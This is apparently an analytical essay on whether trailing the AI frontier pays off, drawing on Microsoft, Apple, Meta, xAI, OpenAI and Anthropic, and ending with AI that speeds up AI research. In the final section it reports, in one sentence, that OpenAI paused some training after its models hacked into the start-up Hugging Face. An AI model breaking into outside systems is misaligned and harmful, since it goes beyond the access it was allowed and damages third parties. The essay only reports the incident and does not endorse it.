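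Microsoft's first large in-house model of this period, MAI-1-preview, came out in August 2025. *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that it ranked 13th on LMArena, where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. In October a new agreement with OpenAI lifted the restrictions. Neowin's *Microsoft aims to reduce dependency on OpenAI* reports that Microsoft kept a 27% stake in OpenAI and access to OpenAI's models until 2032.

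Six months after that, and a year after the "tight second" interview, Suleyman said "We must deliver the absolute frontier" and gave 2027 as the target, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). Later the same month, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, but it lost some of the advantage that had made second place comfortable, because rival cloud providers could now offer the same models.

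In June 2026 Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model trained without distilling another company's model. In Microsoft's tests it scored 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 95.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on graduate-level science and multi-step coding tasks, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, which found no independent evaluations at the time. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) claims a tie with Opus 4.6 on one coding benchmark. Anthropic had released both Claude models that February, so Microsoft was about four months behind on its own most favourable evidence.

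Microsoft's announcements in November 2026 were again about price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) says that its MAI Code 2 model reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. These claims imply that Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and performs about 2% better, so the saving depends mainly on which rival Microsoft chooses for the comparison. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* adds that the comparisons use selected benchmarks and that some of the price advantage may come from promotional discounts.

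In April 2025, Suleyman proposed developing a specialised model that would be nearly as good as the leader's and much cheaper. Microsoft's products still follow that plan more closely than its statements do. The company says it is also developing a general-purpose frontier model, and its progress towards the 2027 target will help show whether it intends to lead.

### Apple buys instead of building

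Apple announced a more personal version of its Siri voice assistant in June 2024 and postponed it in March 2025. It had its own models, including one small enough to run on a phone, but in January 2026 it turned to a competitor, Google. The two companies said in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology for several years. Apple said it chose Google's technology because it was "the most capable foundation" for its models.

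Apple and Google did not disclose the terms of their deal. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Apple's AI features will still run on its own devices and servers, so Apple keeps its relationship with customers and control of their data.

Teece's theory explains why this could be a good deal for Apple. Apple owns the complementary asset, the phones that people already carry, and several companies can supply a good model. If rivals keep matching one another within months, no supplier can charge Apple much for being slightly ahead. But Apple also lost time. According to the joint statement, the new Siri was due in 2026, at least a year and a half after Apple first announced it.

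A company that licenses its models is roughly as far behind as its supplier, plus the time it needs to adapt them. Google held the ECI record for 23 days in late 2025, shortly before its deal with Apple. On 1 September 2026, its best measured model was almost five months behind Anthropic's. A multi-year contract can therefore leave Apple with a supplier that has fallen behind, although Google could just as well move ahead again. If Google stayed behind, Apple would have to switch suppliers or resume building its own models, and resuming gets harder the longer it leaves the research to Google.

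### Meta and xAI spend to catch up

Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he expected Llama models to become the industry's most advanced starting in 2025, and that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models. The policy made sense for a company that makes its money from advertising. Free models put pressure on rivals' prices, and outside developers improved the tools that Meta used.

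Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and fell well short of that forecast, and Meta postponed the largest version. In June, Meta regrouped its AI staff as Meta Superintelligence Labs and paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the new group, which released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. By then Meta had missed its target of leading, and it also gave up its open-weight approach for Muse Spark, its best model.

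xAI was in a hurry from the start. Musk wrote in July 2024 that being faster than any other AI company was the only way for xAI to catch up, and gave this as his reason for building its data centre himself. Two months later he said that his team had finished the first stage, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* contrasts the more than 100,000 chips behind a Grok model, xAI's equivalent of Llama, with the roughly 15,000 that Microsoft used for MAI-1-preview. At $30,000 a chip, that is at least $3 billion of equipment against $450 million.

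The table gives each company's distance from the frontier in months, converted from ECI scores, with DeepSeek for comparison. The first two columns measure distance from the trend in the best scores up to February 2026, and the last measures distance from the best model at the time.

| Company | Smallest lag | Largest lag | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) | 6.3 |
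| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) | 6.3 |

Meta's lag of 19.5 months includes time after Llama 4's release, since a lag keeps growing until the next release. Llama 4 was already nine or ten months behind when it came out. The new group then closed about 13 months of the gap in half a year. Meta had changed its staff, leadership and computing budget all at once, so nobody can say which change contributed most.

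xAI went from almost a year behind to one month behind between April and July 2025. The change was probably less abrupt than that, because xAI had shown its Grok 3 model to subscribers in February but did not sell it to developers until April. Still, reaching the frontier two years after its founding was remarkable. Staying there was harder. xAI has never held the ECI record, and 14 months after Grok 4 it was more than five months behind. It has kept to its plan of building computing power quickly, and since February 2026 it has had a larger parent to help pay for it, Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

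DeepSeek, despite its shortage of chips, was level with Meta on 1 September 2026 and less than a month behind xAI.

### Why a follower needs research of its own

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a company can use knowledge that spills over from others only if it already knows something about the subject. They defined absorptive capacity as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. A company builds this ability largely through its own research, so its research produces both discoveries and the ability to understand other people's.

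In their model, a company's useful knowledge is:

M + γ(θR + T)

M is a firm's own research, R is its rivals' research, θ is the share of R that leaks, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities. Absorptive capacity, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M. The model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin has no such term, so leaked research reaches every rival, including those that do no research.

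Suppose rivals do 100 units of research, 80% of it leaks, T is zero and γ equals M / (M + 40). A company that does no research absorbs none of the 80 units that leak. With 10 units of its own research, it absorbs a fifth of them and has 26 units of knowledge in total. With 40, it absorbs half and has 80. The 30 extra units of research add 54 to its knowledge, so a follower that cuts research to save money also learns less from its rivals. For the same reason, spillovers can lead a company to do more research, because there is more to absorb.

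Cohen and Levinthal also argued that absorptive capacity accumulates. A company that stops investing while a field moves quickly may not see why the next development matters, and may find it too expensive to return. They thought companies would struggle to buy this capacity quickly, since much of it is knowledge of how the company itself works.

Microsoft is the best test of the basic idea, because it had better access to a leader's work than almost any other follower. It licensed OpenAI's models and intellectual property and ran the computers. Its own first large model still came 13th. Microsoft had made earlier models by distilling OpenAI's or adapting DeepSeek's R1. However, the contractual cap on model size could instead explain the weak start. After the cap was removed, Microsoft needed only about eight months to produce MAI-Thinking-1. Some of the staff came from Inflection, the start-up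 Suleyman previously ran, and from the leading AI companies.

Microsoft now makes an argument close to Cohen and Levinthal's. In its June announcement, it said that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited", because a model that imitates another depends on its teacher's design choices and adapts badly to new situations. Microsoft has a commercial reason to make this argument, since it sells to businesses that worry about where training data came from. DeepSeek has relied partly on other companies' models and is about six months behind the frontier, so if imitation is a disadvantage, it isn't a crippling one.

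Apple needs less absorptive capacity than the others because it buys a finished product. It must still be able to tell which supplier is best and fit the model to its devices. It risks losing the ability to return to frontier development, and it would discover that loss only if it tried.

Meta is harder to explain by absorptive capacity, because it had run a well-known AI research laboratory since 2013 and still fell almost 20 months behind. Cohen and Levinthal can account for this, since they held that absorptive capacity also depends on how well knowledge moves between a company's departments. But a theory that explains success by research and failure by poor communication is hard to disprove unless someone measures the communication beforehand. The idea is also easy to apply loosely, and *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counts more than 10,000 works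 that cited it in its first 20 years, with many different interpretations.

xAI counts against the claim that a company can't buy absorptive capacity quickly. It had no history of research, but its founding team came from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and within two years it was almost level with the leader. In AI, much of the relevant knowledge seems to travel with a few dozen people. The basic idea survives, because xAI did need people who could do frontier research, but the long accumulation inside one company seems to matter less.

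### Did following save money?

Microsoft saved money on individual models. MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb used for DeepSeek's models, its pre-training took about twice as much computation as V3's. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, that would have cost roughly $10 million. Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion, or about $10 million every half hour.

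Most of that money goes on data centres, which Microsoft needs whether its models lead or trail. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports capital spending of $118.1 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Microsoft also rents out these data centres to customers who use other companies' models, and sales at Azure, its cloud business, rose 48% in a year to $33.2 billion in the quarter. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left after its investments.

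Meta uses its data centres mainly for its own products, so it has no comparable rent to offset their cost. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending forecast to $135 billion and reported that its free cash flow had turned negative, according to Martin (2026) in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. Its shares fell about 7% the next day. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also had negative free cash flow that quarter, although its cloud business, like Microsoft's, earns rent from its data centres. Some of Meta's spending supports its advertising and would have happened anyway.

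Microsoft made its largest gain by investing early. It put about $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2023 and aimed for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, says there that the investment worked out "because we took the risk". Metz, Ford and Mekelburg report testimony from a Microsoft executive that the partnership's total cost, including data centres and hosting, would pass $100 billion by June 2026. Windows Central's *Microsoft made $30 billion from OpenAI in 2 years* (2026) puts the revenue at about $30 billion. Microsoft's 27% stake covers the remaining $70 billion if OpenAI is worth more than about $260 billion. When the companies revised their agreement in October 2025, Microsoft valued the stake at about $135 billion. This calculation is crude, because revenue is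 not profit and the data centres have years of use left, but the profit is mostly a return on backing the eventual leader.

Microsoft benefited less from releasing products early. It had a coding assistant and an office assistant before most rivals, but Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* argues that it lost that lead to ChatGPT among consumers, and to Claude and the coding tool Cursor among programmers. Microsoft told some employees to stop using Anthropic's coding tool, partly because of the cost and partly to improve Copilot.

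Apple is the only one of the four that clearly spent less. Its reported $1 billion a year is under 1% of the low end of Meta's 2026 spending forecast. But since January 2026 Apple has hardly been a follower, because it saves money by buying from another company instead of competing to build the best model. For the other three, which kept competing, any savings on individual models were small compared with the cost of talent, chips and data centres.

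These four companies can't show whether trailing is a good strategy in general. Each began from a different business, changed its plan at least once or had an unusually rich owner, and none can be compared with an otherwise similar company that led. Estimates of how far Microsoft trails the frontier also rest largely on its own tests. All four were rich enough to survive a bad model, which makes them as unrepresentative as the surviving pioneers in the older market studies. Inflection, Suleyman's former company, was also a follower, but it stopped trying to build frontier models after Microsoft hired him and much of its staff in March 2024.

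## ChatGPT and who gains from building the market

OpenAI tested whether the public wanted a general-purpose chatbot, so Microsoft, Apple, Meta and xAI did not have to. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and announced a million users five days later. The bank UBS estimated that about 100 million people used it in January 2023, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on ChatGPT's user figures from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

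With ChatGPT, OpenAI became the first company to persuade large numbers of people to use a language model for ordinary work and study. Meta had already put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, and the companion app Replika was several years old, so in Golder and Tellis's terms OpenAI was closer to an early leader than to a pioneer.

### What OpenAI paid for

OpenAI got the public's attention by letting anyone use ChatGPT free, and it still runs the service for more than a billion people who don't subscribe. The cost of serving them and the cost of research are two reasons it lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, figures reported in Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

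Rivals could benefit from much of this spending. Someone who has learned on ChatGPT how to ask for a summary or correct a bad draft can do the same in Claude or Gemini. OpenAI also showed that people would pay for a chatbot. It began charging $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus in February 2023, and Anthropic and Google later set almost the same price for their own subscriptions.

The leader's legal disputes can help followers too. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles as training data. A ruling that such training is lawful would benefit every developer, including those that spent nothing on the case. But followers have also had legal costs of their own. Two of the first American rulings on the question came in June 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. Both judges accepted the training as lawful in those cases, but Anthropic later agreed to pay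 authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books.

OpenAI kept the ChatGPT name and its users' habit of opening it, but those users were also the obvious people for rivals to recruit. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through online technology forums. It recorded 49 switches of main assistant to Claude, Gemini, Grok or Mistral, 40 of them from ChatGPT. The sample is small, and a high number isn't surprising because ChatGPT had the most users to lose.

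### A billion weekly users

OpenAI publishes the weekly figures in this table, and nobody outside the company can check them. The first two figures for paying users are media estimates, and the last two come from OpenAI.

| Date | Weekly users | Paying users | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – | – |
| December 2024 | 300 million | about 15.5 million | 5% |
| July 2025 | about 700 million | about 35 million | 5% |
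| February 2026 | over 900 million | over 59 million | 7% |
| December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | over 100 million | 8% |

OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). ChatGPT passed a billion in August 2026 and added another 200 million in the next two months. *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026) reports the most recent figures, which OpenAI gave on 2 December.

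ChatGPT has also moved into search, Google's main business. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google does. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI did not give the source of its Google figure or the period it covers. An outside estimate from mid-2025 put ChatGPT's volume at 12% of Google's.

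### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI but far fewer customers, about 40 million by its own count. It had to publish detailed accounts when it filed to go public in October 2026. OpenAI is still private, so some of its figures come from unnamed people who saw what it told investors. Annualised revenue is recent sales, usually a month's, projected over a year.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
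|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6 billion annualised (company) | $386 million in the year (filing) |
| 2025 | over $20 billion annualised (company) | $4.6 billion in the year (filing) |
| April to June 2026 | about $6.7 billion (worked out from unnamed sources) | $11.6 billion (filing) |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion (unnamed sources, then its finance chief) | $17 billion (filing) |
| September 2026, annualised | $50 billion or $70 billion (unnamed sources) | $71 billion (filing) |
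| October 2026, annualised | – | $81 billion (filing) |

OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its finance chief, as reported in Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Anthropic's 2024 figure comes from *Anthropic Has No Moat* (Lasn, 2026), which took it from another analyst's reading of the filing. The figures for the latest quarter and October come from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

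The lower estimate of OpenAI's annualised revenue in September, $50 billion, is easier to believe than the $70 billion one. Annualised revenue of $70 billion means sales of $5.8 billion that month, which leaves only $4.2 billion of the quarter's sales for July and August together. Monthly sales would have had to fall below their spring average and then nearly triple. At $50 billion, September's sales would be $4.2 billion, which fits steady growth over the quarter. The $70 billion might still be right if it includes something the quarterly figure leaves out, such as contracts that have not started.

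The two companies also calculate revenue differently. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and lists the seller's share as a cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. This makes Anthropic's revenue look higher relative to OpenAI's, but not by enough to change which company is ahead. All of Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs came to about 20% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and subtracting that full 20% would still leave third-quarter revenue of $13.6 billion.

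### Why a later entrant grew faster

Anthropic came late to chatbots and programming tools. It released Claude in March 2023 and its programming agent, Claude Code, almost three years after Microsoft's coding assistant went on sale.

Selling to businesses that pay by usage explains much of Anthropic's growth. A chatbot subscriber pays the same $20 regardless of use, but these businesses are billed more as their programmers hand over longer tasks. They provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At September's rates, Anthropic was earning about $1,800 a year per customer and OpenAI about $42 per weekly user. The two figures count different kinds of customers, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

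Claude was also more popular with programmers than with the general public. Zou surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of them but handled 33% of coding tasks, compared with 39% for ChatGPT. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

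Anthropic reached those businesses without having to build its own sales network, because companies could buy Claude through the cloud accounts they already had with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports that these sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. In Teece's terms, the cloud companies own a complementary asset, and they charge for it. Fees to Anthropic's sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year. If all of that went to the three cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of every dollar of Claude sales. They also sell competing models and can see Anthropic's prices.

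Anthropic's faster growth did not last. Its revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter but by 47% in the third, when OpenAI's rose by nearly 50%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and a greater focus on agents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also blames the quality of Anthropic's summer models, which many users disliked.

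### How far distribution takes Google

Google added Gemini to Android phones, the Chrome browser and Gmail, where it could reach people who had never looked for a chatbot. It also put AI-written answers on its search page. Microsoft did much the same with Copilot in Windows and Office. Zou's survey shows how often people who used an assistant in the past month made it their main one.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Share of users who made it their main one |
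|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 33% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 12% |

Gemini reached almost as many people as ChatGPT, but the share who came to rely on it was only half as large. Existing distribution evidently helps more with getting people to try an assistant than with getting them to prefer it. It was still very valuable to Google, whose assistant was in clear second place.

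Zou works at the company Profound and recruited respondents through an online panel. About 32% of the ChatGPT users in the survey had a paid plan, compared with 8% of users worldwide. The survey therefore reflects people who are keener or richer than the average user, even after Zou weighted the answers by age and education.

### What could hold a customer

Most people who use AI assistants have tried more than one. Four in five of Zou's respondents had, and 82% of the more technical group that Awan and colleagues surveyed had used at least two in six months. These figures are weak evidence for Awan and colleagues' conclusion that switching costs are negligible, because people can try a second assistant without giving up the first. Only 43% of Zou's respondents relied on different assistants for different tasks.

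Zou also asked people why they stayed with their main assistant. Of all the platforms' users, Claude's rated habit lowest, at 3.3 on a five-point scale, and Gemini's rated switching costs lowest, at 2.9. Both scores are near the middle of the scale, so these reasons mattered somewhat even on the platforms where they mattered least.

An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and preferences gives better answers than one that has to start again. *The Memory Wars* (2025) compares leaving such an assistant to a "cognitive amputation" and predicts a winner-take-all market. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues more carefully that stored memories raise switching costs unless customers can take them to another company. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how many people stay with an assistant because of its memory. Users can often reduce the loss by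 asking the old assistant to write down what it knows about them and giving the text to the new one.

**Integration into work.** In a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut down the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). The figure exaggerates how hard it is to switch suppliers, because a sudden shutdown is much harder to cope with than a planned change. Something close to a shutdown happened in summer 2026. Jan Karstens, of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by turning them off for everyone. He said that teams that had planned for this barely noticed, while the others had to scramble. The difficulty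 of switching therefore depends partly on how a customer builds its software.

Many of Anthropic's customers have contracts that let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to customers that commit to a minimum spend over several years. By June 2026 these commitments were worth about $10.8 billion, less than one quarter's revenue.

The net revenue retention of about 900% in Anthropic's filing measures growth in use far better than how hard it is for customers to leave. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend $900 on average. The figure would be the same if half of those customers had left and the other half had raised their spending 18-fold.

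**Brand.** Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a rival. First impressions may have caused this, but people who came from a rival also had another tool to compare it with, and people who started on ChatGPT and disliked it may have left before the survey. Zou's results on trust suggest that a strong brand matters most before people have used the product. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but did not use it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% for Claude. Among Claude's users, 76% ranked Claude in their top three. Of people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more.

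### Does a larger audience make a better model?

A company can learn from its users' ratings, corrections and abandoned conversations. If that improves the model and the better model attracts more users, the company with the most users keeps increasing its lead. This data feedback loop would be a network effect, because each user would benefit from other people's use of the product.

The usual objection is that the value of extra data falls quickly. Suppose a company wants to know which of two styles of answer people prefer. With 10,000 ratings, its estimate has a margin of error of about one percentage point. With a million, the margin is 0.1 points. A leader with 30 million ratings would cut it to about 0.02 points, and no user would notice the improvement.

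The leader can keep learning from rare questions long after its knowledge of common ones has stopped improving. A question that one person in ten million asks each week reaches a company with 1.2 billion weekly users about 120 times a week, but a company with 40 million only four times.

OpenAI's audience has not kept it ahead of rivals in capability. Anthropic has set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index several times with a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. That counts against a strong feedback loop in which general conversations with users help improve the models. A smaller loop may exist in programming, where Claude has a large market share and a test can show immediately whether code works. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) lists learning from customer feedback among Anthropic's plans for growth. But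 by default, neither company trains its models on data from business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

### Can a lead last without network effects?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI products have few of the network effects that let a first mover keep its dominance. Lasn says Claude doesn't work better for one customer because another uses it, and he thinks a customer can replace the model in an afternoon. Arbel and Tokson also cite a 2023 internal memo in which a Google engineer warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting defence against competitors. They concede that both sides have strong arguments and that such defences may yet emerge.

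Business customers have behaved much as this argument predicts. In *Demand for LLMs*, a 2025 analysis of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, demand for a new model jumped on release and settled within a few weeks. On Vercel, which offers a similar service, open models handled 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to have moved their cheap work to open models and kept paying Anthropic for the rest. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so it can't rely for long on what it has already built.

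Developers who use OpenRouter or Vercel have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may switch models more often than most developers. Even on OpenRouter, a new Claude model took users mainly from the previous Claude, not from rivals. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a report for investors, argues that leads on benchmarks fade within months while switching costs remain, because companies have built Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software. The report does not measure those costs.

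Consumer use of ChatGPT is the best evidence against Arbel and Tokson. OpenAI lost its year-long lead in capability in early 2024, and ChatGPT's weekly audience has since grown about tenfold. In June 2026, when Anthropic took the capability record, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for 58% of Zou's respondents. A company can apparently keep most of a consumer market through habit and a familiar name, without network effects. But OpenAI also held the capability record for most of the time between those dates, so many users may have stayed because ChatGPT was usually the best product or close to it. Market shares alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

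Consumers may also find it harder to leave in future. In September 2026, after both surveys had finished, OpenAI introduced agents called dots. A dot watches a user's email and calendar, signs in to websites with stored passwords and, with the user's approval, pays for things. Replacing a dot means setting all this up again, which takes more work than starting a new chat. The amount of work will depend on whether rival agents can connect to the same accounts through shared technical standards.

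## AI that speeds up AI research, and whether a lead can become permanent

A better AI model can help its maker build the next one, which wasn't true of a better disk drive. Building a model means writing code, running experiments and judging the results, and models now do part of that work. The company with the strongest model therefore also has the best AI help with its research. In the older industries, leads mostly eroded as followers copied the leader's products, hired its staff and undercut its prices. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead could instead grow with each generation of models.

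The mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in 1965, when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about what the term covers. The narrower question for competitors is whether the leader gains more from its own model than followers gain by learning from the leader.

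### A rule for the gap

Suppose a leader is G points ahead of a follower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Over a year, its better model speeds up its research and adds f × G to the gap. Meanwhile spillovers, such as published papers, departing employees and distillation, let the follower close s × G. The gap a year later is:

G × (1 + f − s)

The gap widens if f is larger than s and closes if f is smaller. The table starts with a gap of 8 points, the average distance between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. The values of f and s are invented.

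| Feedback (f) | Spillover (s) | Gap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 19.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 22.0 | 43.0 |

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 20-point gap is a lead of about 17 months. A leader can reach that gap if its AI greatly speeds up its research, or if it leaks less knowledge to followers.

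Feedback can widen a lead even when it is weaker than spillovers. A leader usually has other advantages, such as more chips, that add to its lead every year regardless of the lead's size. If they add 4 points a year, the gap settles at 4 / (s − f), where s is the share of the gap that spillovers close each year and f is the share that feedback adds. With s at 0.6, raising f from 0.1 to 0.4 widens the gap from 8 points to 20. The lead still does not grow without limit, and it would start to shrink if the leader lost its other advantages.

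The rule measures the gap in capability. If AI speeds up research at every company, that gap can widen even while a follower stays six months behind. Six months is 7 points if the frontier gains 14 points a year, and 14 points if it gains 28.

### What the companies measure

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4, or "leads", for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. It had not reached AL5, where it would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use alone,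 in any area.

To estimate how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads, Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages, and used AI to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The estimate also depends on how the work is divided, since a project counted as ten tasks can have a higher AI-led share than the same project counted as one.

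The 26% doesn't measure speed either. If it means 26% of working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go about 35% faster. The gain could be larger if Claude also helps with the remaining work, but it is smaller if Claude leads many tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI, but research could go 50% faster without reaching that threshold. Public data don't show a jump either, since the highest ECI score rose at about the same rate before and after Claude began leading much of Anthropic's research. But models released by September came largely from research done when Claude's share of the work was still low, so any effect might appear only in later models.

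OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the starting share, so the increase could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also disclosed, in its September update on automating research, that it had paused some training after its models hacked into the start-up Hugging Face. More automated research can bring more incidents, which can slow the research down.

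Both companies are measuring themselves and have reasons to want a high number. Investors like to hear that AI is already building AI, and Anthropic also uses the figures to argue that the public needs more information about the pace of development. Its plan to let outside evaluators see internal data might eventually make the index easier to check.

Even honest staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

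### Whether the feedback is strong enough

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. In their model, this "self-sustaining acceleration" happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1.

The first is the return to research, which is how fast training methods improve relative to how fast companies increase their research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The second is how much one extra ECI point raises research effort, which nobody has measured directly. The third is how much the ECI rises when methods improve. Past models suggest a value of 6.5, which means that a threefold improvement in methods adds about 7 points.

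The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure is about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% a point, while 15% a point would have meant a ninefold gain. The comparison is loose because the engineers were rating Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

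However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, each of them was worth 19%, which is over the threshold. If the gain was only twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported to METR, each of those 8 points was worth 9%. The answer depends on how accurately engineers estimate their own speedup, and the METR trial gives reason to doubt their estimates. Cunningham and colleagues do expect the figure to be rising.

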